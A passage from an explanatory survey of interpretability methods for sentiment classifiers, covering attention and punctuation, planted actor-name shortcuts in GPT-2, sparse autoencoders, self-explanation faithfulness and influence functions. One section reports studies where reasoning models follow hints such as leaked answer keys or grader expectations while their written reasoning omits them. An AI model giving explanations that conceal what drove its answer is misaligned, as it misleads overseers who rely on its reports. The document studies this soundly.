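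The model can use a comma's position to collect information from the words before it, even though the comma itself has no sentiment. Tigges and colleagues call this summarisation. When GPT-2 processed the template reviews, some attention heads moved sentiment information from the adjective and verb to a later occurrence of "movie", and other heads read it from there to predict the next word.

They studied this more closely with short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. Pythia-2.8b had to predict whether one of them would feel "excited" or "nervous" about a gala. The researchers kept the attention weights fixed and replaced the information that attention heads read at certain positions with that from a story with the opposite preference. Replacing it at the whole phrase, such as "John hates parties,", reduced the logit difference between "excited" and "nervous"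 by 75%. Replacing it only at the phrase's words reduced the difference by 38%, and only at the commas by 37%.

Punctuation mattered more relative to words when irrelevant text delayed the rest of the story. In versions where a full stop ended each phrase, the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the words when the story continued immediately, and 1.15 times the effect after 22 tokens of irrelevant text.

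A high score on a comma may therefore reflect the sentiment of a whole clause. In the Vance review, the network could store the praise for the acting at the comma after "judge". Attention weights might then highlight the comma, and a developer might dismiss the score as noise or think the classifier relies on punctuation. Deleting the comma would not show whether the score reflects the clause's sentiment, because the network could collect the same information at another token. Scores based on removing input words are less likely to have this problem, since removing "superb" also changes the information collected at the comma.

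Other models may use punctuation differently. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on logic questions. They set activations to zero either at the full stops and question mark or everywhere else. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good accuracy in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of the DeepSeek model's 24 and none of the Gemma model's. The task was not sentiment, and zeroing is a crude intervention, but the result is a reason to check each model before interpreting scores on its punctuation.

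### Tests on newer models

Sentiment is still easy to read from the activations of newer models. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) reports about 90% accuracy for probes on the middle layers of Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Probing the last token did not always work best. But a successful probe shows only that the information is available, and the model may not use it.

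Removing a direction from a model's activations gives better evidence that the model uses it, provided that researchers measure the effect on the model's own answers. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) wrote roughly 50 short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, averaged the activations within each category, and took the direction along which the nine averages differed most. Removing it lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 5.5 points for Llama-3-8B, 15.8 for Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 for Qwen3-8B. Removing random directions lowered it by less than one point.

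These drops are hard to interpret because the labels came from a probe that Radwan trained on the unaltered activations. The probe can fail when its input changes, even if the model would still answer correctly. Adding the direction to the activations changed the sentiment of generated text in Llama and Mistral models but not in Qwen models, although Qwen3-8B had the largest drop in the removal test.

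Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) used the models' own answers in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*. They took directions for eight emotions from labelled online comments and removed all of them from one layer of two Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy on tweets fell by 9.3 points in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 9.7 points in the 3-billion-parameter model. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 0.5 points, respectively.

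That comparison exaggerates the difference, because removing the emotion directions also changed the activations much more than removing random ones did. Khan and colleagues therefore repeated the test with changes of equal size. Performance on tweets then fell only 2.4 and 1.1 points more for the emotion directions than for random ones. On SST-2 the differences were 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was significant after a correction for multiple tests.

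The second test has its own bias. To match the size of the random changes, the researchers could remove only part of the emotion information, about 40% in the smaller model and 20% in the larger one, judging by the average sizes they report. The test shows that the models are somewhat more sensitive to these directions than to random ones, but it does not measure the directions' full contribution to the answers.

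A single direction may also be too simple a description. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote positive and negative versions of 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time. Each event appeared in four tones and for four audiences, including specialists and children. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, they averaged the difference between positive and negative versions of 155 events across all tones and audiences to find a shared direction. On events held back for testing, the average difference over the four tones and the average over the four audiences each pointed in nearly the same direction as the shared one, with median cosines of 0.95 to 0.98.

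For individual pairs, however, that shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared difference. Averaging hides the rest because differences specific to one text tend to cancel out. Du and colleagues found that the remainder varied systematically with tone and audience. Removing the shared direction could therefore leave some of what distinguishes a positive text from a negative one.

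Positive and negative sentiment may take effect in different layers. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) patched small Llama and Qwen models using sentences on the same topic, such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", a version with "rejected", and a neutral version about receiving an email. Venkatesh measured whether the model was about to reply with words like "congratulations" or words like "sorry". The effect of bad news peaked 14% to 27% of the way through the network, and that of good news at 53% to 66%.

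The early peak needs checking. Bad news lowers this measure, so searching for the highest value instead of the largest change in either direction would pick layers where the patch had little effect, and those could well be early layers.

### How GPT-2 uses an actor's name

A planted cue is easier to trace than sentiment, because researchers know what the model should not have learned. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used software to find actors' names in IMDB reviews and replaced some of them so that one "good" actor appeared only in positive training reviews and one "bad" actor only in negative ones. They shortened each review to two sentences around a name and trained GPT-2 to answer "A" for negative and "B" for positive.

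The planted names appeared in just 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, or 72 reviews. (One passage in the paper gives 0.03%, evidently a misprint.) The researchers then tested about 10,000 other reviews with the original name and with each planted name. Average accuracies over four training runs, in per cent, were:

| Test reviews | Good actor | Original name | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
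| Negative | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 30 points on positive reviews and 36 on negative ones, an average of 33. When the planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. Even when each actor appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and a fifth of those had the opposite label, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 4 points.

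To find out how the bad actor's name affected the label, Eshuijs and colleagues applied path patching to 200 positive reviews containing the name, using random names of the same gender and token length for comparison. They worked backwards from the answer and found that the largest direct effects on the label came from three attention heads in the last two of GPT-2's 12 layers. The head with the strongest effect was in the final layer. It attended more to the bad actor's name than to a random name, and it pushed the answer further towards "negative".

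Eshuijs and colleagues used another round of patching to find what these heads depended on. Feed-forward networks at the name's position mattered most, especially the one in the first layer. They conclude that early layers add information about the actor to the name's activations, and that late heads copy that information to the final position as evidence for a label.

They checked this account by running reviews with random names while copying in only the relevant activations from runs with the bad actor. On positive reviews, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, compared with 63.5% when the reviews actually contained the bad actor's name. By their calculation, the circuit reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, so the rest of the effect must come from other parts of the model.

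In GPT-2, a name contributes a fixed bias towards a label, because its activations cannot contain anything from later words, such as the complaint "I fell asleep". Eshuijs and colleagues describe the heads as making a decision before the model has processed the whole review, but the answer depends on all the evidence that reaches the final position, including evidence from the rest of the review. This other evidence can outweigh the name's bias, as it did in more than half of the positive reviews with the bad actor.

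### Head-based Token Attribution

These findings led Eshuijs and colleagues to a new importance score, Head-based Token Attribution. It first selects the set *H* of heads whose output at the final position *T* changes the logit difference by more than a chosen threshold. The score of token *i* is then

$$\text{HTA}(i) = \sum_{(l,h)\in H} A^{l,h}_{T,i}\;\text{LD}\big(x_i^{\,l-1}\,W_{VO}^{\,l,h}\big), \qquad \text{LD}(z) = z\cdot(u_A-u_B)$$

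where *A* is the attention that head *h* in layer *l* pays from the final position to token *i*, and *x* is the residual stream at that token just before the layer. The matrix *W<sub>VO</sub>* converts *x* into what the head would write if it attended only to that token. The vectors *u<sub>A</sub>* and *u<sub>B</sub>* convert the result into logits for the two labels. If a head pays 40% of its attention to "Vance" and the name's information would change the logit difference by 5, the name gets a score of 2 from that head.

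Unlike an attention weight, this score reflects which label the information at a token supports. It requires one run of the model and no gradients, whereas LIME took 3,000 runs in the study.

Eshuijs and colleagues compared the new score with LIME and integrated gradients on 1,000 positive reviews, each in two versions, one with the bad actor's name and one with a random name. A good method should give the planted name a score that is clearly larger in magnitude. The new score and LIME ranked planted names above random ones about equally well, and both did better than integrated gradients. The new score separated the two groups by a wider margin relative to their spread, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off for flagging suspicious names. The comparison somewhat favored the new score, because the researchers had designed it after studying how the same kind of model handles the same kind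 of cue.

Switching off the selected heads reduced the average accuracy loss from misleading names from 30 points to 6 in the tested model, and changed accuracy on reviews with the original names by less than one point. The repair worked much better for the bad actor's name, which afterward lowered accuracy on positive reviews by only 0.8 points. The good actor's name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11.3 points. The earlier search for heads had used only the bad actor, so it may have missed some that respond to the good one.

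All of these results come from one small model released in 2019 and one type of cue. An actor's name occupies a few adjacent tokens, whereas the topic of a review is spread over many words, so topic bias may work differently. Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that if a model summarises the sentiment of a whole review at its final full stop, the method will misleadingly give the full stop the highest score. The repair may be less effective in larger models because later heads can take over from those switched off.

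### Sparse autoencoders

Patching works best when a researcher already suspects a cue and can write two versions of a text. A sparse autoencoder can suggest cues that nobody has thought of. It is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, give its two steps as

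$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where *x* is the activations at one token, *a* lists how strongly each feature is active, and *x̂* is the reconstruction. The function σ sets many of the features to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make *x̂* as close to *x* as possible while keeping most features inactive.

There are more features than numbers in *x*, so each can specialise. Ideally, one becomes active for mentions of dogs and another for sarcasm, without anyone labelling either. To name a feature, Jiang and colleagues show a language model ten phrases that activate it and ten that don't, and ask what the first ten have in common. The name is a guess based on these examples, and some features have no clear meaning.

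One study used features from Llama 3.3 70B to search collections of text for pairs of concepts that often occur together but have unrelated names. One test hid ten artificial texts, including Croatian texts full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The search found the planted connections, while a language model that read the texts directly found them in only some of ten reshuffled versions. A similar search of the training data for the language model Tülu 3 led to a cue that the model had learned. Mathematics questions in a particular format made it add "I hope it is correct" to its answers.

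### SAEfarer

The most useful features to examine in a classifier are those connected with its mistakes. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for finding them. The main example is a BERT model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The model's activations have 768 numbers per token, while the autoencoder has 6,144 features, only eight of which can be active at each token.

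SAEfarer lets the user choose a predicted label and a true label, then ranks features by the percentage of their activating articles that have both. A user who chooses "business" as the prediction and "science and technology" as the true label will see features that often accompany that mistake. The user can also rank features by their overall error rate. In a sentiment classifier, searching for negative reviews misclassified as positive could reveal a feature for popular actors, even if each name occurred only a few times.

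A high rank does not show that the feature caused the mistakes. A feature for sarcasm might rank high because sarcastic reviews are hard to classify, not because the classifier treats sarcasm as praise. Kerrigan and colleagues state that their rankings show only correlation. To show that the classifier relies on a feature, researchers have to change the feature's activation and run the classifier again, as in the removal method SHIFT and the benchmark SAEBench.

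The rankings also treat weak and strong activations alike, although weak ones tend to be less specific. One feature was most active for space shuttles, but it was also weakly active for articles that mentioned a person who "shuttled" between places or fans of *Star Trek*. Errors on such articles count towards the feature's score even if they have nothing to do with spacecraft.

Kerrigan and colleagues tried the tool with five PhD students who worked on interpretability and already knew about sparse autoencoders. Each spent 30 minutes exploring the news classifier. They generally liked the rankings and gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100. But they saw only short extracts from the articles, so they sometimes couldn't tell whether the classifier was wrong or the article was mislabelled. Some also found features they could not interpret, or whose behaviour they could not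 reproduce with their own sentences. The researchers did not plant a spurious cue for the students to find, so the study measured the tool's usability but not how reliably it reveals faults.

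## Explanations that language models write themselves

A prompted language model can explain its own label in words. Anyone can ask for this, since it needs no gradients, activations or extra software. If a model labels the Vance review positive, it might write that the reviewer calls the performance superb. This reason sounds plausible whether or not the actor's name influenced the label.

A model can offer three kinds of explanation:

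- A reason written after the label cannot have influenced it, because the label already exists.
- Reasoning written before the label, known as chain of thought, can influence it, because the model reads its own earlier tokens as it writes.
- A list of important words, with or without scores, can come before or after the label. Researchers can compare it directly with the scores from LIME or leave-one-out.

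### Two ways to test an explanation

One way to test an explanation is to change a feature that the model named and check whether the label changes. Suppose a language model scored the Vance review exactly as the word-count model does and gave "superb" as its reason for a positive label. Deleting "superb" lowers the score from +0.3 to −1.6 and reverses the label, so the explanation passes. But replacing "Vance" with a surname of zero weight also reverses the label, and the explanation left out the name. The test can't detect this omission because it can only cast doubt on reasons that the model gave.

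The other test inserts a cue and checks whether the explanation mentions it. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, distinguish four outcomes. In this invented example, a developer adds "Vance" to 100 reviews:

| | Explanation mentions the name | Explanation omits the name |
|---|---|---|
| Label changes | 15 | 5 |
| Label stays the same | 20 | 60 |

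Many studies use only the top row, which gives this model 15 out of 20, or 75%. A model that mentioned the name every time would score 100%, although its explanations would not show when the name mattered. Cheah and colleagues therefore use the correlation between influence and mention over all the texts:

$$\frac{15\cdot 60-5\cdot 20}{\sqrt{20\cdot 80\cdot 35\cdot 65}} \approx 0.42$$

If the explanations always mention the name, or never mention it, the correlation counts as zero. The measure still misses any influence too weak to change the label.

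*Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the concepts that most affect a model's answers with the concepts its explanations mention. This method can cover topics, which have no single word to insert into the input or look for in the explanation.

### Early tests on film reviews

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to label 100 sentences from the Stanford treebank and give every word an importance score from −1 to 1. In other versions of the task, ChatGPT listed only the few most important words.

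| What ChatGPT wrote | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label only | 92% |
| Label, then scores | 88% |
| Scores, then label | 85% |
| Label, then word list | 83% |
| Word list, then label | 80% |

Chance could explain some of these differences, since each point of accuracy is one sentence, but accuracy was lower with every type of explanation. It was lower even when the label came before the explanation, because the prompt already contained the request to explain. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites this kind of effect as a reason to doubt self-explanations, because asking for one may change the decision it is supposed to explain.

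Huang and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT's token probabilities, so they used its stated confidence instead. When ChatGPT gave the label before its scores, those scores and LIME's both had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.20 for leave-one-out. Sufficiency was similar, at 0.22 for ChatGPT, 0.20 for LIME and 0.23 for leave-one-out. ChatGPT produced its scores along with the label, while LIME needed an average of 183 altered sentences and about 20 minutes per explanation.

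The methods ranked the words very differently despite their similar results, and the tests were probably too coarse to show which method was best. Deleting a single word left the model's stated confidence unchanged for 54.5% of words when the model gave the label first and for 82.6% when it gave the scores first.

ChatGPT also seemed to be imitating scores more than measuring each word's importance. Sentences averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used an average of only 5.69 different scores per sentence when it gave the label first and 2.72 when it gave the scores first. When Huang and colleagues put examples with finer scores in the prompt, ChatGPT copied some of them. In one new sentence, it gave "great" 0.825 and "the" 0.033, the same values as in the examples.

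Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, avoided confidence scores altogether. They tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models on IMDB, two question-answering tasks and a language inference task, using only texts that the models had classified correctly. Each model explained its label in three ways:

- It edited the text so that the label should change.
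- It listed the words without which nobody could determine the label.
- It blacked out those words itself.

The model then classified the altered text in a new conversation, where it could not see its earlier answer. The edit passed if the label changed as requested. The other two explanations passed if the model could no longer classify the text. The prompt allowed it to answer "unknown" in that case.

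On IMDB, edits worked best for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and blacked-out reviews for the larger Falcon model. The largest Llama 2 model's edits were faithful only on IMDB, and its word lists only on the inference task and one of the question-answering tasks. Rewording the prompts made little difference. A good result for one combination of model, task and explanation is therefore weak evidence about other combinations.

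### Larger models write better edits

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, repeated the editing test on film reviews with ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. In one version, the model first listed the words behind its label and then edited only those. The researchers also measured what share of the edits fell on passages that people had marked as evidence. The results for six of the models, in per cent, were:

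| Model | Label changed, direct edit | Label changed, words listed first | Edits on marked evidence, direct edit | Edits on marked evidence, words listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 3.0 | 3.5 | 33.3 | 29.5 |
| Llama, 8B | 79.9 | 93.5 | 35.9 | 46.2 |
| Llama, 70B | 82.4 | 89.4 | 43.9 | 58.4 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 16.6 | 11.6 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| Qwen, 7B | 64.8 | 80.9 | 33.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen, 72B | 94.0 | 82.9 | 54.3 | 59.8 |

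Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that listing the words first makes edits look more human but less faithful. Their film results support the first claim better than the second. The edits matched human evidence more closely for nine of the ten models, but the share of changed labels rose for six models and fell for four, including the three largest Qwen models.

A changed label is also weak evidence that a model can identify the reasons for its own predictions. In the paper's example, the model rewrites a sentence that calls a film dull and predictable so that it calls the film engaging and enjoyable. Almost any competent classifier would label the two sentences differently, even one that had also relied on an actor's name.

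### Reasoning written before the label

Sentiment labels seem to depend less on written reasoning than answers to mathematics questions do. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) estimated that, for two DeepSeek-R1 models, the written steps were necessary for the answer 36% to 40% of the time on SST-2 and 91% to 93% of the time on mathematics.

An unnecessary step may still be accurate, since several steps can contain the same evidence. But the model may also have chosen a label before writing any reasoning, which *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls a pre-committed answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found signs of this in prompts with no inserted cues. Models often wrote reasoning that justified a biased answer, and their activations partly revealed the bias before the reasoning began.

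Turpin and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence that a model's written reasoning can omit a cue that affected its answer. As Young (2026) explains in *Lie to Me*, the team added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the example answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. These features systematically changed the models' answers but did not appear in the written reasoning.

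Young also reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) applied a similar test to models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young then tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on 498 multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, adding hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the suggested answer. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint, as judged by two methods.

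| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keyword search, then three other models |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| All cases | 69.7 | 82.6 |

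The keyword search counted any mention of the hint, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. This helps explain the large gap for the professor's opinion, which a model can mention without stating that it determined the answer.

By Claude's judgments, individual models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The measured rate therefore depends on the hint and the judge as well as the model.

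The final answer reveals even less than the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. A user who sees only a label and a short justification could miss a cue that the full reasoning mentions.

Training can make explanations more faithful, at least for the kind of cue used in training. Cheah and colleagues rewarded Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for mentioning an inserted word or a user's opinion exactly when it had changed their answer. The correlation between a cue's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664 on the training tasks, which included natural language inference, and up to 0.691 on other tasks. Training on one kind of cue transferred weakly,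 if at all, to the other.

In a separate experiment, the models were trained to say yes or no when asked whether a cue had changed their answer. They became much better at this but still often left the cue out of their explanations. An explanation that omits a cue therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks information about the cue's effect.

### Importance scores turned into prose

A language model can also write a summary of another classifier's importance scores. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a tool for comparing explanation methods, does this to help people who find long lists of scores hard to read. The language model receives the scores, so it does not have to infer why the classifier assigned its label. A good summary should therefore match the scores, although it will repeat any faults in them.

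Lungu and Trăușan-Matu (2025), in *Explaining Explanations using Large Language Models*, found that language models can add unsupported claims when they summarise the output of explanation methods. They ran a DistilBERT sentiment classifier on IMDB reviews and had ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMA summarise the output of LIME, SHAP and Anchors. Anchors lists words that are sufficient to keep the label the same but does not score them, yet the summaries often called a listed word positive or negative. One such word was "not", which could have come from "not bad" or from "would not watch again".

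Claude's summaries of LIME and SHAP scores were generally good when the classifier was right. When the classifier was wrong, Claude sometimes emphasised words that supported the correct label rather than the classifier's label. After the researchers told it the classifier's prediction, Claude corrected the label it had stated but left most of the explanation unchanged.

The language models also made arithmetic mistakes when they combined the scores of several words. ChatGPT called a phrase with a score of −0.174 the most influential, then mentioned another phrase with about twice that score. The prompts told the models to leave out the numbers, and without them a reader could not have spotted this error.

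Lungu and Trăușan-Matu judged the summaries by reading them and did not measure error rates, so their study shows that these errors occur but not how common they are. They report 480 experiments, but their description implies only 240 summaries, from eight reviews (two for each combination of predicted and correct label), three language models, two methods and five prompts.

Their approach did help to find a fault in the classifier, which labelled short negative reviews positive too often. In one invented review, it gave "decent" a higher score than all the complaints together. The researchers also believe they found mislabelled IMDB reviews, but one of their two examples is doubtful. Its text calls a Carrot Top film a "masterpiece" and gives it 10/10, but the review is labelled negative. The label reflects a score the writer gave separately from the text, so the praise was probably sarcastic.

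A summary of scores is easy to check, unlike a model's account of its own reasons. *How good is my story?* (2024) uses a second language model to extract the claims from a summary. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) compares each feature's claimed rank, direction and value with the original SHAP table and sends any errors back for correction.

Such checks still find mistakes in recent summaries, although the newest studies use tables of personal data instead of reviews. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), the two smallest language models got the direction of a feature's effect right only 71% to 76% of the time. Language models also invented reasons when nothing in the prompt seemed to support an unfavourable decision. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that summaries for a credit-risk model failed even a minimal check, and argues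 that a wrong summary is worse than a wrong table because readers prefer prose.

### Predicting what the model will do next

An incomplete explanation can still help someone predict a model's behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, treat this as a measure of faithfulness. A second model sees a question and the first model's answer, then predicts the first model's answer to a similar question. It does this once without the first model's explanation and once with it. If *A* is the share of correct predictions, the score is

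$$\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, they remove 6 of the 20 points of error and score 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes/no questions about people's health, work and income, among other subjects. The explanations improved predictions for every model, with scores from 11% to 36.5%.

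Any sensible explanation could produce this improvement, so the researchers also tried explanations by other models that had given the same answer. These scored 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. A model's own explanations therefore seem to contain some information about it that other models' explanations lack, but most of the improvement did not depend on that information.

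Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It chose not to steer, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to steer.

People may benefit less from these explanations than language models do. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations raised 28 people's accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

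Researchers could test whether explanations help predict a sentiment classifier's labels by giving people or models a review, its label and the explanation, then asking what label the classifier will give after the actor, topic or opinion is changed. Their predictions should be better than those made without an explanation or with one from another model. The test also needs edits that make the classifier respond differently from a sensible reader, because otherwise people or models could predict the label just by judging the sentiment themselves. For example, if changing the name "Vance" reverses the label, an explanation that mentions only the reviewer's boredom will lead to the wrong prediction.

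## Tracing cues to training data and removing them

A classifier that relies on the name "Vance" usually learned to do so from reviews in its training data. Finding those reviews can show a developer what to change. A heatmap of one new review shows at most that the name affected the prediction, not where the classifier learned to rely on it.

### Influence functions

The direct way to measure the effect of a training review is to remove it, retrain the classifier and compare the outputs. Doing this for each of the 25,000 training reviews in IMDB would take 25,000 training runs. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts an older statistical tool to estimate this effect without retraining.

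Let θ stand for all the weights of the model, *L*(*z*, θ) for its error on training text *z*, and *n* for the number of training texts. Training looks for the weights with the lowest average error. Removing *z* moves that lowest point slightly, by approximately

$$\theta_{-z}-\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

The gradient shows how strongly *z* was pulling on each weight. *H*, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the average training error and measures how much the training set as a whole resists a change in each direction. The effect on a new text *x* follows from the change in the weights. If *z* had been absent, the error on *x* would have been higher by about

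$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(x,\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

A model with one weight shows how good the approximation is. Suppose it outputs *w* for every review that mentions Vance, and training minimises the average of ½(*w* − *y*)², where *y* is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. With 300 positive and 100 negative reviews, *w* is 0.5. The gradient for a negative review is 1.5 and the Hessian is 1, so removing one negative review should raise *w* by 1.5/400 = 0.00375. The true change is 0.00376. A positive review has a gradient of −0.5 and therefore a third of the influence. Koh and Liang point out that texts with a high error can dominate a model in this way.

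The estimate is less accurate for groups of reviews. Adding up the estimates for all 100 negative reviews gives a rise in *w* of 0.375, but removing them would raise *w* by 0.5, to 1.

The theory also assumes that the training error has a single lowest point and that training reached it. Neither assumption holds for BERT. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a logistic regression on handwritten digits. For neural networks, they added a correction to the Hessian and argued that the estimates were still informative.

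### Influential examples for sentiment and inference

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, tested whether influence functions work for BERT. They trained one model on 10,000 examples from SST-2 and another on 10,000 sentence pairs from MNLI. For each test text, they ranked the training examples by their influence on the model's predicted label, removed a tenth of them and retrained. The table shows the average change in the model's confidence in its original prediction, in per cent.

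| Examples removed | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive | −6.00 | −11.62 |
| Most opposed | +0.17 | +2.01 |
| Least influential | −1.30 | +1.01 |
| Random | −1.67 | +0.13 |

Removing the supportive examples clearly had the largest effect. But this test covers groups of 1,000 examples, so it doesn't show that the order within a group is right. That order matters because a developer would read perhaps the top ten.

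Han and colleagues then compared influence with gradient times input. In the sentiment model, training examples that contained the highest-scoring word of the test sentence tended to be more influential. Deleting that word replaced about 35% of the ten most influential examples, compared with 16% for a word with a middling score. In the inference model, the two methods gave conflicting results. Han and colleagues conclude that word scores may be enough for sentiment, while influence functions suit tasks that depend on relations between words. But a sentiment classifier can also depend on such relations, for example in "not good".

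They looked for one specific cue, word overlap between the two sentences, which the model could mistake for a sign that the second follows from the first. They measured whether overlap was more common among the most influential training examples, whether those examples supported or opposed the model's prediction. They tested the model on HANS, a set of artificial pairs in which the first sentence contains every word of the second. Influential examples had high overlap, and this pattern was equally strong whether or not the model gave the answer that the cue suggests. The pattern was about a fifth as strong for ordinary MNLI pairs.

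This is suggestive, but similar texts often influence each other for other reasons. The most influential examples for a review of a Vance film may well be other reviews of Vance films, even if the model ignores the name. Han and colleagues therefore call a cue's presence in influential examples a necessary but not sufficient condition for reliance on it. The method was also slow, taking about ten minutes on one graphics card to score 10,000 training examples for a single prediction.

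### Highlighting words in the training reviews

A list of influential reviews doesn't show what the reviews have in common. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) therefore score the words inside the influential training texts. One version scores tokens using the gradient of a training text's influence with respect to its tokens. It finds the top token in each text among the most and least influential 10%, then lists the tokens that come up most often. Another version trains a word-count classifier to tell the most influential texts from the least influential and reports the words with the largest weights.

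They tried these methods on a BERT model trained on 5,000 IMDB reviews, using 100 test reviews that contained a numeric rating. Replacing each rating with its opposite, such as 9 for 1, changed the model's label in 34% of the reviews, so the model relied on ratings. The table shows how often a number from 1 to 10 was among the top five tokens.

| Method | Ratings found |
|---|---|
| Gradient, test review only | 64% |
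| Integrated gradients, test review only | 78% |
| Influential training reviews, all words counted equally | 0% |
| Influence with gradient | 98% |
| Influence with word-count classifier | 48% |
| Similar training reviews with word-count classifier | 99% |

The best combinations beat ordinary importance scores, but results range from 48% to 99% depending on the combination. The 0% for influence alone is not a fair result, because counting all words equally favours words such as "the".

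The methods also found cues that the researchers had not known about. In a model that detects offensive tweets, these included the tokens "!", "@" and "white". Masking "white" changed the label of 33.3% of the tweets containing it, while masking a random token changed 1.8%. Some of those changes may have been reasonable, because removing the word can change what an insult means.

In a small study, nine graduate students looked for cues that the researchers had planted in IMDB reviews, such as common first names that appeared only in positive training reviews. Each student saw ten misclassified reviews per method and could test sentences on the model. They identified 47.0% of the cues with the combined method, 31.6% with integrated gradients and 3.7% with influential reviews alone. Most gave up early when they had only the influential reviews. The students knew that the cues were particular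 words, which made the task easier than finding an unknown fault.

All of these methods start from texts where the cue affects the model. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the biggest caveat to their approach is that it needs a good set of such texts. If no test review mentions Vance, the search is unlikely to find her name.

### Tracing a cue to a stage of training

The fault may also lie in a different body of text. BERT reads books and Wikipedia before it sees any labelled reviews, and a chatbot goes through several further stages. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, ask how a model would have behaved if the updates from one stage had not happened. If γ measures the model's performance on text *x*, θ stands for the final weights and θ<sub>−*S*</sub> for the weights without stage *S*, the effect of the stage is

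$$\tau_S = \gamma(x,\theta)-\gamma(x,\theta_{-S})$$

Computing θ<sub>−*S*</sub> exactly would mean repeating all later training. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate how each later update would grow or shrink the change from skipping one update, then add up the results for all updates in the stage. Unlike the basic influence formula, this method accounts for the order of training and for settings such as the learning rate. A developer needs to compute the estimate only once per stage and can then apply it to any number of texts.

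The method reportedly identifies training stages associated with spurious correlations in image classification and toxicity detection. For a sentiment classifier, it could indicate whether to repair the labelled reviews or examine the earlier training. It doesn't identify the texts within a stage, and because it adds up small approximate changes, it may be inaccurate when a stage changed the model a lot.

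### What a repair needs to know

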